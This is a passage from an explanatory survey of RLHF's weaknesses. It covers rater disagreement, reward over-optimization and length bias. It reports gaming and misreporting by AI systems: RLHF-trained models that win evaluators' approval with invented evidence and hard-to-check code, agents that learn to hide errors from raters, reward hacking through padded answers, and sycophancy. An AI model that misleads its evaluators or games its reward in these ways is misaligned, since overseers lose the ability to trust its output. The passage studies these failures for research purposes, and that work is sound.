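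Sparrow became more biased in some respects even as it broke fewer rules. Its score on Winogender, a test of how models link pronouns to occupations, rose from 0.06 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means always favouring the stereotype. On questions that gave too little information to answer, its average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, apparently because it had become less willing to say it didn't know. A rater probing one conversation for a stereotype would be unlikely to notice a bias that shows up only across many answers.

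An editable reward makes side effects easier to predict but doesn't remove them. In Gaebler and colleagues' experiments, giving more weight to helpfulness also made models more harmful, because the test used requests where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. The added weight also moved some models' political answers to the left, especially Gemma's when the reward strongly favoured conservative arguments. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness. Scores for general knowledge and instruction following changed little across the settings, although some models scored lower than before fine-tuning.

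### Later training can undo a correction

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They compare a model to springs joined end to end. Under the same force, a stiff spring stretches less than a soft one, and in their theory the size of a dataset acts as its stiffness:

force ∝ size of the dataset × change in KL divergence from it

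If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, a small amount of further training should move the model roughly 1,000 times further from the alignment data than from the pretraining data. The theorem behind this simplifies training in stages by treating the model as if it had trained on all the datasets together and by making assumptions about how the data is distributed.

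Ji and colleagues tested whether supervised fine-tuning moves a model back to an earlier state more easily than forward to a later one. They saved three checkpoints of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers and vice versa. Moving backwards gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so this is only indirect evidence that going back is easier.

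In a second experiment, which measured behaviour, the team fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models that had seen more good examples did better before training on the bad ones, but their performance then fell faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. Larger models and models with more pretraining lost their good behaviour faster, which suggests that developers can't rely on scale to make corrections last.

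These experiments used models of up to 13 billion parameters. They show that further training can quickly reverse the effects of fine-tuning, but because they didn't include RLHF, they don't show whether corrections made with RLHF last longer than those made with SFT. Researchers have also found that some unwanted behaviour can survive later safety training.

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) argues that RLHF is fragile because it corrects a model's outputs without reorganising how the model produces them. Chai compares this to keeping order in a city with police but no property rights or traffic laws. In his view, a model whose internal organisation still allows bad behaviour is "one clever prompt away" from it, and people can't check every step when a system takes thousands. He proposes dividing models into competing modules in which bad behaviour would be disadvantageous.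 The argument fits Ji and colleagues' results, but it applies equally to SFT. Meta's red-teaming also suggests that repeated correction can make a model considerably harder to attack, though not fully secure.

### Examples, comparisons or a written rule

None of these projects corrected the same fault in all three ways, so any comparison of the effort each way requires is rough. Demonstrations take little effort when the fault is narrow and developers know what the right answer looks like. For example, Meta used 1,000 date-related examples to teach Llama 2 to take the date of a question into account, and the model did so consistently in dozens of manual tests.

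When training its model to be safe, Meta switched from collecting demonstrations to collecting comparisons after a few thousand examples, because the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the annotators'. Across the whole project, Meta collected about 50 times as many comparisons as demonstrations. If each comparison took two-thirds as long as a demonstration, as in WebGPT, the comparisons would have required over 30 times as much labour. Many of Meta's researchers initially preferred supervised fine-tuning but came to regard reinforcement learning as cost-effective, though they were judging the whole project rather than the cost of fixing a particular fault.

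Each round also requires more than the raters' time, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls repeated RLHF effective but expensive and slow. Some projects gather several kinds of feedback at once. For BlenderBot 3, another chatbot that Glaese and colleagues discuss, people marked individual replies as good or bad and could suggest better ones, so the project collected both judgements and demonstrations.

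A written rule needs the least new human work. Meta added instructions such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" to hostile prompts, then fine-tuned the model to give the resulting answers without the instruction, so nobody had to write or rank them. However, the method made some good answers vaguer, so Meta kept a new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original. The method therefore still relied on the many human comparisons used to train that reward model.

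Developers can change a weight in Gaebler and colleagues' reward without collecting new judgements, though they still have to retrain the model after each change. Building the reward requires writing hundreds of criteria and revising them until a model can score them consistently.

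## What raters' choices measure and whose values they average

Every correction in RLHF depends on raters' choices. If raters pick answers because they sound confident, the reward model learns to score confident wording higher. Even when every choice is sincere, developers have to combine the choices of people who want different things.

### How often raters agree

Ouyang and colleagues report that the labelers who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), compared with the 50% expected from random choices. The researchers on OpenAI's earlier summarising project agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the labelers weren't unusually careless. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives agreement rates of 63% to 77% across three large projects.

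Disagreement limits how well any reward model can predict a single labeler's choice, but the agreement rate alone doesn't determine the limit. Suppose that on every pair, 83.6% of labelers favour the same answer. Two labelers then agree 0.836² + 0.164² = 72.6% of the time, and a reward model that always picks the popular answer is right 83.6% of the time. Now suppose that labelers are unanimous on 45.2% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. They still agree 72.6% of the time, but the best possible reward model is right only 72.6% of the time. OpenAI's reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers from their training groups, so their accuracy was between 0.2 and 11.2 percentage points below the best possible.

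High agreement doesn't show that raters are right, because people who share a shortcut, such as preferring sentences copied from the source, will also agree reliably. InstructGPT's unscreened labelers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened group did.

### The pull of confident wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested which errors affect raters' judgements. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A different group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source lowered it much less, probably because they take more effort to check.

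Crowdworkers also had trouble judging one fault at a time. As an attention check, the researchers included some texts that answered a different request. The instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Crowdworkers correctly marked these texts as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, apparently because a bad first impression made them suspect other faults.

To study tone, Hosking and colleagues told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers. The researchers themselves then checked 300 examples for each kind of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in texts of every tone, but they missed more in the assertive ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

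A reward model trained on such judgements would tend to favour confident phrasing whether or not the claim was true. It is less clear that RLHF has made models more assertive in practice. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models tested, but the models also differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. InstructGPT's excessive hedging suggests that instructions to raters can also make a model less assertive.

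### Swapped choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if someone reversed their choice. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and then explained each choice on a new page. Four times per person, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none of theirs.

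One question asked why people call Lucifer the "morning star". A participant chose the response that explained the link with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised that response as specific and accurate.

This is weaker evidence against RLHF than it may seem, because the swap came after the choice, and ordinary data collection records the choice the rater made. The page also showed only one response, so participants had to remember the text to notice the swap. Someone can choose for good reasons and forget the wording a minute later. Some participants who missed the swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice. The experiment does show that raters' explanations are poor evidence of why they chose an answer, and that raters are unlikely to catch a recording error. A more direct concern is that Wu's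 participants agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's public dataset only 56.1% of the time.

Wu also trained reward models on data with some of the labels reversed. Reversing 10% of them lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, which few developers would notice. For a small model, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, compared with about 33% for a larger model.

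A smaller reward gap does limited harm if the answers stay in the same order. Suppose 90% of people prefer one answer to another and 10% of labels are reversed at random. The recorded share falls to 82% and the reward gap from 2.2 to 1.5, but the same answer still gets the higher reward. If all gaps shrank in proportion, developers could compensate by weakening the KL penalty. Errors concentrated on close pairs did more damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, almost no useful signal remained. That is a worst case, because raters who can't tell two answers apart will get only about half of such pairs wrong.

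### Choices with no settled preference behind them

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research to argue that many recorded judgements don't express a stable preference. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, a response that researchers call a non-attitude. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they respond differently to "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate".

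Ghafouri and colleagues propose testing whether each rater's judgements are consistent. Developers would ask a rater to judge the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, change the order in which items appear, or compare the rater's judgements of related items. If the answers vary widely, developers should exclude them, give them less weight or improve the question.

They applied the idea to two datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot replies, the same person's scores for two near-identical items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, they examined 281 pairs of ratings for requests that meant the same thing. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71%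 of pairs and differed by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The researchers also sorted 44 of the inconsistencies in PRISM by type and classed 57% as non-attitudes. The 44 cases were chosen for their inconsistency, so the 57% figure doesn't apply to ratings in general. The classification also takes some interpretation, since a rating that swings widely on a simple greeting could reflect boredom as easily as having no opinion. In such a case, the cause may matter little for training, because the rating carries no useful information either way.

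Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistency was related to how harmful they judged requests to be, so it does not average out across raters. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of this relationship may come from the scale, because someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Selecting consistent raters could therefore select strict ones. The researchers leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

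Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence is about scores, while most RLHF uses comparisons. They accept that comparing two concrete answers can be more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences. They also think many judgements in RLHF probably reflect stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better. Their argument is strongest for judgements about values, such as whether an answer on a political topic is appropriate. In response to the objection that repeating questions costs too much, they suggest that developers repeat only a small share of items.

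#### Training raters and changing the question

If the setting helps to form a preference, developers can also design the setting. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a delivery game in which each move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. Raters compared two short stretches of play. In one, for example, the vehicle might collect a coin while driving away from the goal, and in the other drive straight towards the goal without collecting anything. The first has earned more points so far, but the second shows better decisions. The question "Which path do you prefer?" leaves unclear whether raters should judge the points or the decisions, and an algorithm that makes the wrong assumption about which they judged will learn the wrong reward.

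Teaching people to judge by points or by the quality of decisions made their choices follow that rule more closely. Only training on decision quality improved the rewards learned from those choices. When people moved to a different game from the one they had trained on, they still applied the points rule but not the harder decision-quality rule, possibly because they were tired. Rewording the question had a significant effect only in some settings.

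These participants knew exactly what the game rewarded because the researchers had taught them. A person comparing two pieces of advice has no score to go by, so the results may not apply to language. Still, the results suggest that developers should tell raters what to compare and train them to do it. They also confirm that a rater's choice depends partly on how developers ask for it.

### More approval without more correct answers

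A consistent rater can still be wrong, and RLHF might teach a model to exploit the rater's mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested models on two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

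The team first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on human answers and arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder 7B on correct programs, then trained these SFT models further with PPO. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general chatbot comparisons. They had too little human data to train a reward model for the programs, so they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated their evaluators, who tended to write a few simple tests. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, fairly close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts and higher than the 0.49 between human verdicts and actual correctness.

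Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced them, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, SFT → RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, SFT → RLHF |
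|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from chatbot comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the models' correctness hardly changed. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it compares how persuasive their mistakes were. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF.

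Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people. Lack of effort doesn't explain it either, since evaluators used the full three minutes for both question-answering models and spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs than on the SFT model's.

Evaluators could often spot the SFT model's errors because it argued for one option and then the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, including made-up statistics, was more convincing. The RLHF model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One of its incorrect programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the SFT model's incorrect program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set.

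When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. The problem therefore depended on what the reward measured, not just on the use of reinforcement learning.

#### Was this ordinary RLHF?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that major bugs made the original study's training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. On the question task, the reward models scored arguments without seeing the passage, so they could not check answers against it. The model being trained saw only the opening of each passage, which by one estimate lacked the necessary information in more than 85% of cases. It could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

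Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment that used chatbot comparisons, but gave the full passage to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose above 70% during training instead of falling. When they stopped giving both models the full passage but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the choice of model or the reasoning mattered too. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the other two experiments.

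The original team replied that hurried raters can't check a long document either, and that cutting text to fit is common in training. The first point is a fair reason not to give the reward model the passage, but it doesn't justify withholding most of the passage from the model that has to answer. The human results still show that careful people with little time can approve more of a model's answers without those answers getting better, though they are much weaker evidence that standard RLHF usually has this effect.

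In the preference trials at OpenAI and elsewhere, a win rate over SFT measures raters' approval, which on hard questions can rise without any gain in accuracy. This is less of a concern when raters can compare a summary with a short post than when they have no time to check a technical answer.

#### Giving raters help

More time would help with some errors but not all. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people had unlimited time to check a model's summaries and still missed more than half of the critical errors. They class haste and inattention as tractable problems, which better RLHF could address, and people's inability to judge very difficult work as a fundamental one, which would need a solution other than RLHF. They describe the distinction as soft.

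AI tools might extend what people can judge. Wen and colleagues list several, including models that divide a task into smaller parts, generate test cases, write critiques or debate each other. They note that researchers have seldom tested these tools on subtle errors likely to mislead people. They also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on their RLHF model.

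Models that replace human raters have different weaknesses. Wu asked 15 language models to choose between two responses and then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected this false claim, but some relied on rereading the reasons they had just written. Without those reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the claim 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. When Wu pressed the models to change their choice, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

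### Raters who see only part of what happened

An agent that installs software or searches the web does much of its work out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns from raters who see only part of it. In their model, a rater sees an observation o, such as a log file, and forms beliefs about what the agent did. The rater then judges the agent by its average value under those beliefs:

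learned value of o = sum over every possible course of events s of [belief in s, given o] × [true value of s]

Suppose that an agent tries to install a program and fails. A visible error is worth −5 to the user, a hidden error −6, and not trying at all 0. If the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid an error and a 90% chance that it never tried, so the outcome looks worth 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6. Hiding the error therefore raises the apparent value from −5 to −0.6 but lowers the true value from −5 to −6. The incentive to hide it disappears only if the rater thinks the chance of a hidden error is at least 5/6.

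Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. It requires no intention to deceive, since training favours whatever looks better to the rater. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which an agent gives up too much value to show that it did well. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 if the log is quiet, 4 if the log is long and tedious, and doing nothing is worth 0. If a quiet log makes the rater think there is an even chance that the agent did nothing, a success with a quiet log looks worth only 2.5, so the agent will learn to produce the tedious log.

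They prove that these two faults cover all the ways in which such feedback can favour the wrong policy, provided that the same events always produce the same observation. The reason is an identity:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If a policy looks better to raters than the best one but is actually worse, they must overestimate it more than they do the best one, underestimate it less, or both. This result classifies the possible failures but doesn't show how common they are. It also applies to DPO, which learns from the same choices. SFT on demonstrations doesn't reward outputs for how they look to raters, although the demonstrations may contain errors.

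If developers knew what raters believed, they could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action, and found that a version that accounted for raters' beliefs chose the best action in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the feedback did not determine the right reward. The fourth case failed because of the same ambiguity. No amount of feedback can distinguish two outcomes that always look the same to the rater and affect the rater's beliefs in the same way.

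Raters' beliefs about what an AI did are difficult to know outside a simulation. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest describing these beliefs by a few important features instead of every event. In an early experiment, raters praised a simulated robot hand that seemed to be holding a ball but was only in front of it. If developers knew that the raters believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could attribute the praise to grasping rather than to the misleading pose. Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models to help estimate such beliefs, but haven't tested this. A simpler option is to combine many cheap judgements with a smaller number from raters who see everything.

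### Who the raters are

The raters are not a representative sample of the models' users. Casper and colleagues report that about half of OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and about half were aged 25 to 34. At Anthropic, 68% of the selected raters were white. In the summarising project, Stiennon and colleagues describe the 21 labelers who answered a voluntary survey as more likely to be white and American.

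Selection can narrow the range of views further. OpenAI chose labelers partly for their agreement with its researchers, which helps exclude careless workers but can also exclude careful ones who disagree. Casper and colleagues cite studies that found ChatGPT models more politically biased after RLHF, and say the cause remains unclear. Demographic figures alone can't establish the cause, because written guidance and the choice of prompts also affect what raters prefer. Selection can affect supervised fine-tuning too, since the same team of contractors wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations.

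### When people want different things

Suppose that 51 people slightly prefer answer A, 49 strongly prefer answer B, and each reports their own favourite. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives A a reward only log(51/49) = 0.04 higher than B's, which is nearly a tie. If the reference model gives the two answers equal chances, the best policy under a KL penalty with weight β is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.04 / β))

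At β = 1, the policy chooses A 51% of the time, matching the vote. At β = 0.1, it chooses A 60% of the time, and at β = 0.01, 98% of the time, even though 49 of the 100 people preferred the other answer. SFT on one answer from each person would train the model toward choosing A 51% of the time, but a system that always gives the model's most likely answer would still choose A every time.

The comparisons also omit how strongly people prefer one option to the other. If A's 51 supporters each value it 1 point more than B, and B's 49 supporters each value it 10 points more than A, choosing A gains 51 points and choosing B gains 490. Casper and colleagues give an example with a single rater. One kind of action always has value 1, while another has value 10 in 40% of cases and appears worthless in the rest. The second has an average recognised value of 4, but the first wins 60% of comparisons.

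Strength of preference can affect the result indirectly if people with weak preferences often pick the answer they like less. Suppose each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with a reward gap of 0.1 for those who slightly prefer A and 5 for those who strongly prefer B. Those who slightly prefer A then choose it 52% of the time, while those who strongly prefer B choose A less than 1% of the time. A wins 27% of all comparisons, so RLHF favours B. The outcome therefore depends on whether people with slight preferences choose almost at random or reliably pick their favourite.

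#### Three answers and a voting rule

Casper and colleagues warn that when preferences differ, "the majority wins". This is correct with two answers and reliable voters, but the result can be different with three or more answers. When every pair of answers gets the same number of comparisons, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards rank the answers by their total wins, as the voting rule called the Borda count does.

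Add an answer C to the example. The 51 people rank the answers A, B, C, and the 49 rank them B, C, A. If everyone compares every pair, the results are:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51 | 51 | 102 | 0 |
| B | 49 | – | 100 | 149 | 0.71 |
| C | 49 | 0 | – | 49 | −0.80 |

A majority still prefers A to each of the others, but B now has the highest reward, and at β = 0.01 the policy almost always outputs it. B is arguably the better compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second. But the policy switched because developers included C, which nobody ranks first, and not because any rater changed their mind about A and B. The choice of which answers to sample can therefore determine which raters' preference the policy follows.

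Another voting rule would have its own defects. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can always meet three conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, gives no single person control, and ranks any two options using only people's rankings of those two. The Borda count fails the third. Arrow's theorem assumes that people supply only rankings, so developers could avoid it by also collecting how strongly people prefer each option, but they would then need a way to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

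#### Treating disagreement as error or as a difference in values

One response is to work out which raters are reliable. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object that standard training treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. Their method starts with a guess at the true preference for each pair, estimates how often each rater reports it correctly, and uses those estimates to improve the guess, repeating until the estimates settle. Pairs on which reliable raters agree then count for more in training. With equally reliable raters, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote 0.51.

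The method drops pairs it treats as ties from training, and on two datasets it raised their share from about 12% to about 30%. Huang and colleagues added the method to DPO and two similar algorithms and tested two base models. Automatic win rates rose in 32 of 36 comparisons with standard training and fell slightly in the other four. Some gains were large, but many were only a point or two. One dataset did not identify its raters, so the researchers had to use each judgement's position in the record in place of the rater's identity.

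The method assumes that each pair has one true preference. This makes sense if raters disagree because some are careless. If they disagree about values, a consistent minority can look unreliable, and the method will give their choices less weight. Huang and colleagues describe the true preference as a statistical summary, not an objectively correct answer, but the effect on training is the same.

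Developers could instead fit a separate reward to each group, so that the 51 people in the example get A and the 49 get B, but they would need to know which group each user belongs to. Casper and colleagues cite a proof that comparisons alone can't reveal a mixture of different reward functions. Some decisions also have to be the same for everyone, such as which dangerous requests a public chatbot refuses. Developers would still have to decide how much weight to give each group, though separate rewards would let them do so deliberately.

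Separate rewards also don't help if raters share the same values but understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Both can pass every consistency test, so developers would have to ask raters how they interpret the instructions and then rewrite those instructions.

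## What happens when the learned reward is pushed hard

Developers usually test a reward model on ordinary answers. Reinforcement learning then searches for the answers with the highest scores, which are the ones most likely to be scored too high. The learned score can therefore keep rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people make it a target.

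### Why high scores are less reliable

The simplest cause is random error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, an answer with score s has an expected quality of

s × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

When the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 2. With this kind of error, a higher score still means a better answer on average, but quality rises less than the score does.

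Quality can fall if the reward model's errors change as the policy moves away from answers like those in the human comparisons. Suppose every answer in the comparisons has between 50 and 200 tokens, and the longer ones are more informative. A reward model that scores longer answers higher will predict people's choices well. But it will also give a high score to a 900-token answer that is mostly padding, because it was never trained on answers that long. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) add in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a single number can't separately represent everything people care about. A valid proof and an invented argument may get the same score, and training will then favour whichever is easier to produce.

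More comparisons of the same kind may not solve the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that developers typically fit the reward model to answers from the SFT model. A reward model that can't represent human judgement exactly must accept some errors to avoid others, and the best trade-off for the SFT model's answers is not the best one for a later policy's answers. Standard RLHF can therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons of SFT answers.

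### The over-optimization curve

Measuring this effect with people would take a huge number of judgements, because they would have to rate the policy repeatedly during training. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they trained policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

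For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the curve

gold reward = d × (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the SFT model it started from. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to the results, and this β is not the penalty weight. The SFT model's average gold reward is set at zero. The table uses the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4.

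| d | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 149 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The gold reward peaks at about 1.8, when the distance d is about 4.5. By the time d reaches about 12, the gain over SFT is gone, and beyond that the RLHF model is worse than the SFT model. Whether RLHF outperforms SFT can therefore depend on when training stops.

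Larger reward models had a lower β, while α hardly changed. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the peak from 1.8 to 3.1 and moves it out to a distance of 10.3. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. A larger policy gained less from RLHF because it started higher, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

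Best-of-n sampling followed a similar curve, d × (α − βd), with its own constants. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Best-of-n reaches its gains at a much smaller KL divergence than reinforcement learning does, so a divergence that is modest for reinforcement learning can be excessive for best-of-n.

The gold model is always right by definition, so the curve leaves out a failure that occurs with human evaluators. People can prefer an answer that only looks correct, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did.

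#### Later tests of the curve

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can still over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied Gao and colleagues' curve to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The curve fitted well, with about half the typical error of a quadratic fit.

Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

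largest gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. Their argument treats answers as random draws from a bell curve of quality. The best of n draws is typically about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, which is 3.7 for a thousand draws and 5.3 for a million. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so they can't identify anything better than the best of those. Moving the policy further than the comparisons can support only adds risk.

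The test of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest reward model, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M accounted for 99.0%, so the exact square-root form is less certain than the slow growth. Returns diminish quickly under either formula. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises it by only 12%.

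The rule also suggests that developers should let the KL divergence grow roughly in line with log M. This advice may not apply directly to PPO, because Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing answers without training a policy, and PPO increases the divergence far more for the same gain.

### Longer answers

Length is an easy feature for a reward model to learn and for a policy to exploit. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's gain came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three kinds of preferences: WebGPT's human comparisons, votes on technical answers at Stack Exchange, and RLCD, conversations in which a model wrote both the better and worse replies.

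The researchers grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared the SFT and PPO models' scores within each group. Any improvement within a group could not have come from length alone. They also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's models, then compared each model's answers with the SFT model's.

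| Preferences | Average tokens, SFT → PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | PPO's win rate | Win rate with length-only reward | Win rate of longest of 8 SFT answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

On WebGPT's comparisons, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. That estimate is based on few comparable answers, because the lengths of the SFT and PPO models' answers hardly overlapped. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and 15% of the gain was not due to length.

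The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets, which seriously weakens the claim that the learned reward had captured what people value. But the extra words don't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-only model averaged 118 tokens and still beat the SFT model, while picking the longest of eight SFT answers, at 141 tokens, did not help. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages padding and repetition, so the model lengthens its answers with more descriptive text.

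The simulated annotators may themselves favour longer outputs. In OpenAI's summarising trial, which used human judges, length accounted for only about a third of the larger RLHF model's lead over SFT. The share evidently varies a lot with the task, the data and the judge, so a win rate that isn't adjusted for length is hard to interpret.

#### Attempts to remove the length bias

Rescaling the rewards during training cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the shorter answers still won 49% of comparisons with those from ordinary PPO. On the other two datasets, the win rates were 46% and 41%. Leaving long answers out of training worked about as well on WebGPT but made training fail elsewhere. None of the changes to PPO worked well on all three datasets.

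Singhal and colleagues also tried balancing the comparisons so that the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation between length and reward, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, so much of what it had learned was apparently to prefer longer answers. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still rose strongly with length after balancing.

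Correcting for length doesn't prevent over-optimization in general either. In the 2024 experiments with DPO-type methods, a length correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not stop the win rate from eventually declining, and may have made the decline worse.

### How a preference for agreement becomes sycophancy

Sycophancy can begin in the preference data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. A reward model trained on such choices can learn to reward agreement.

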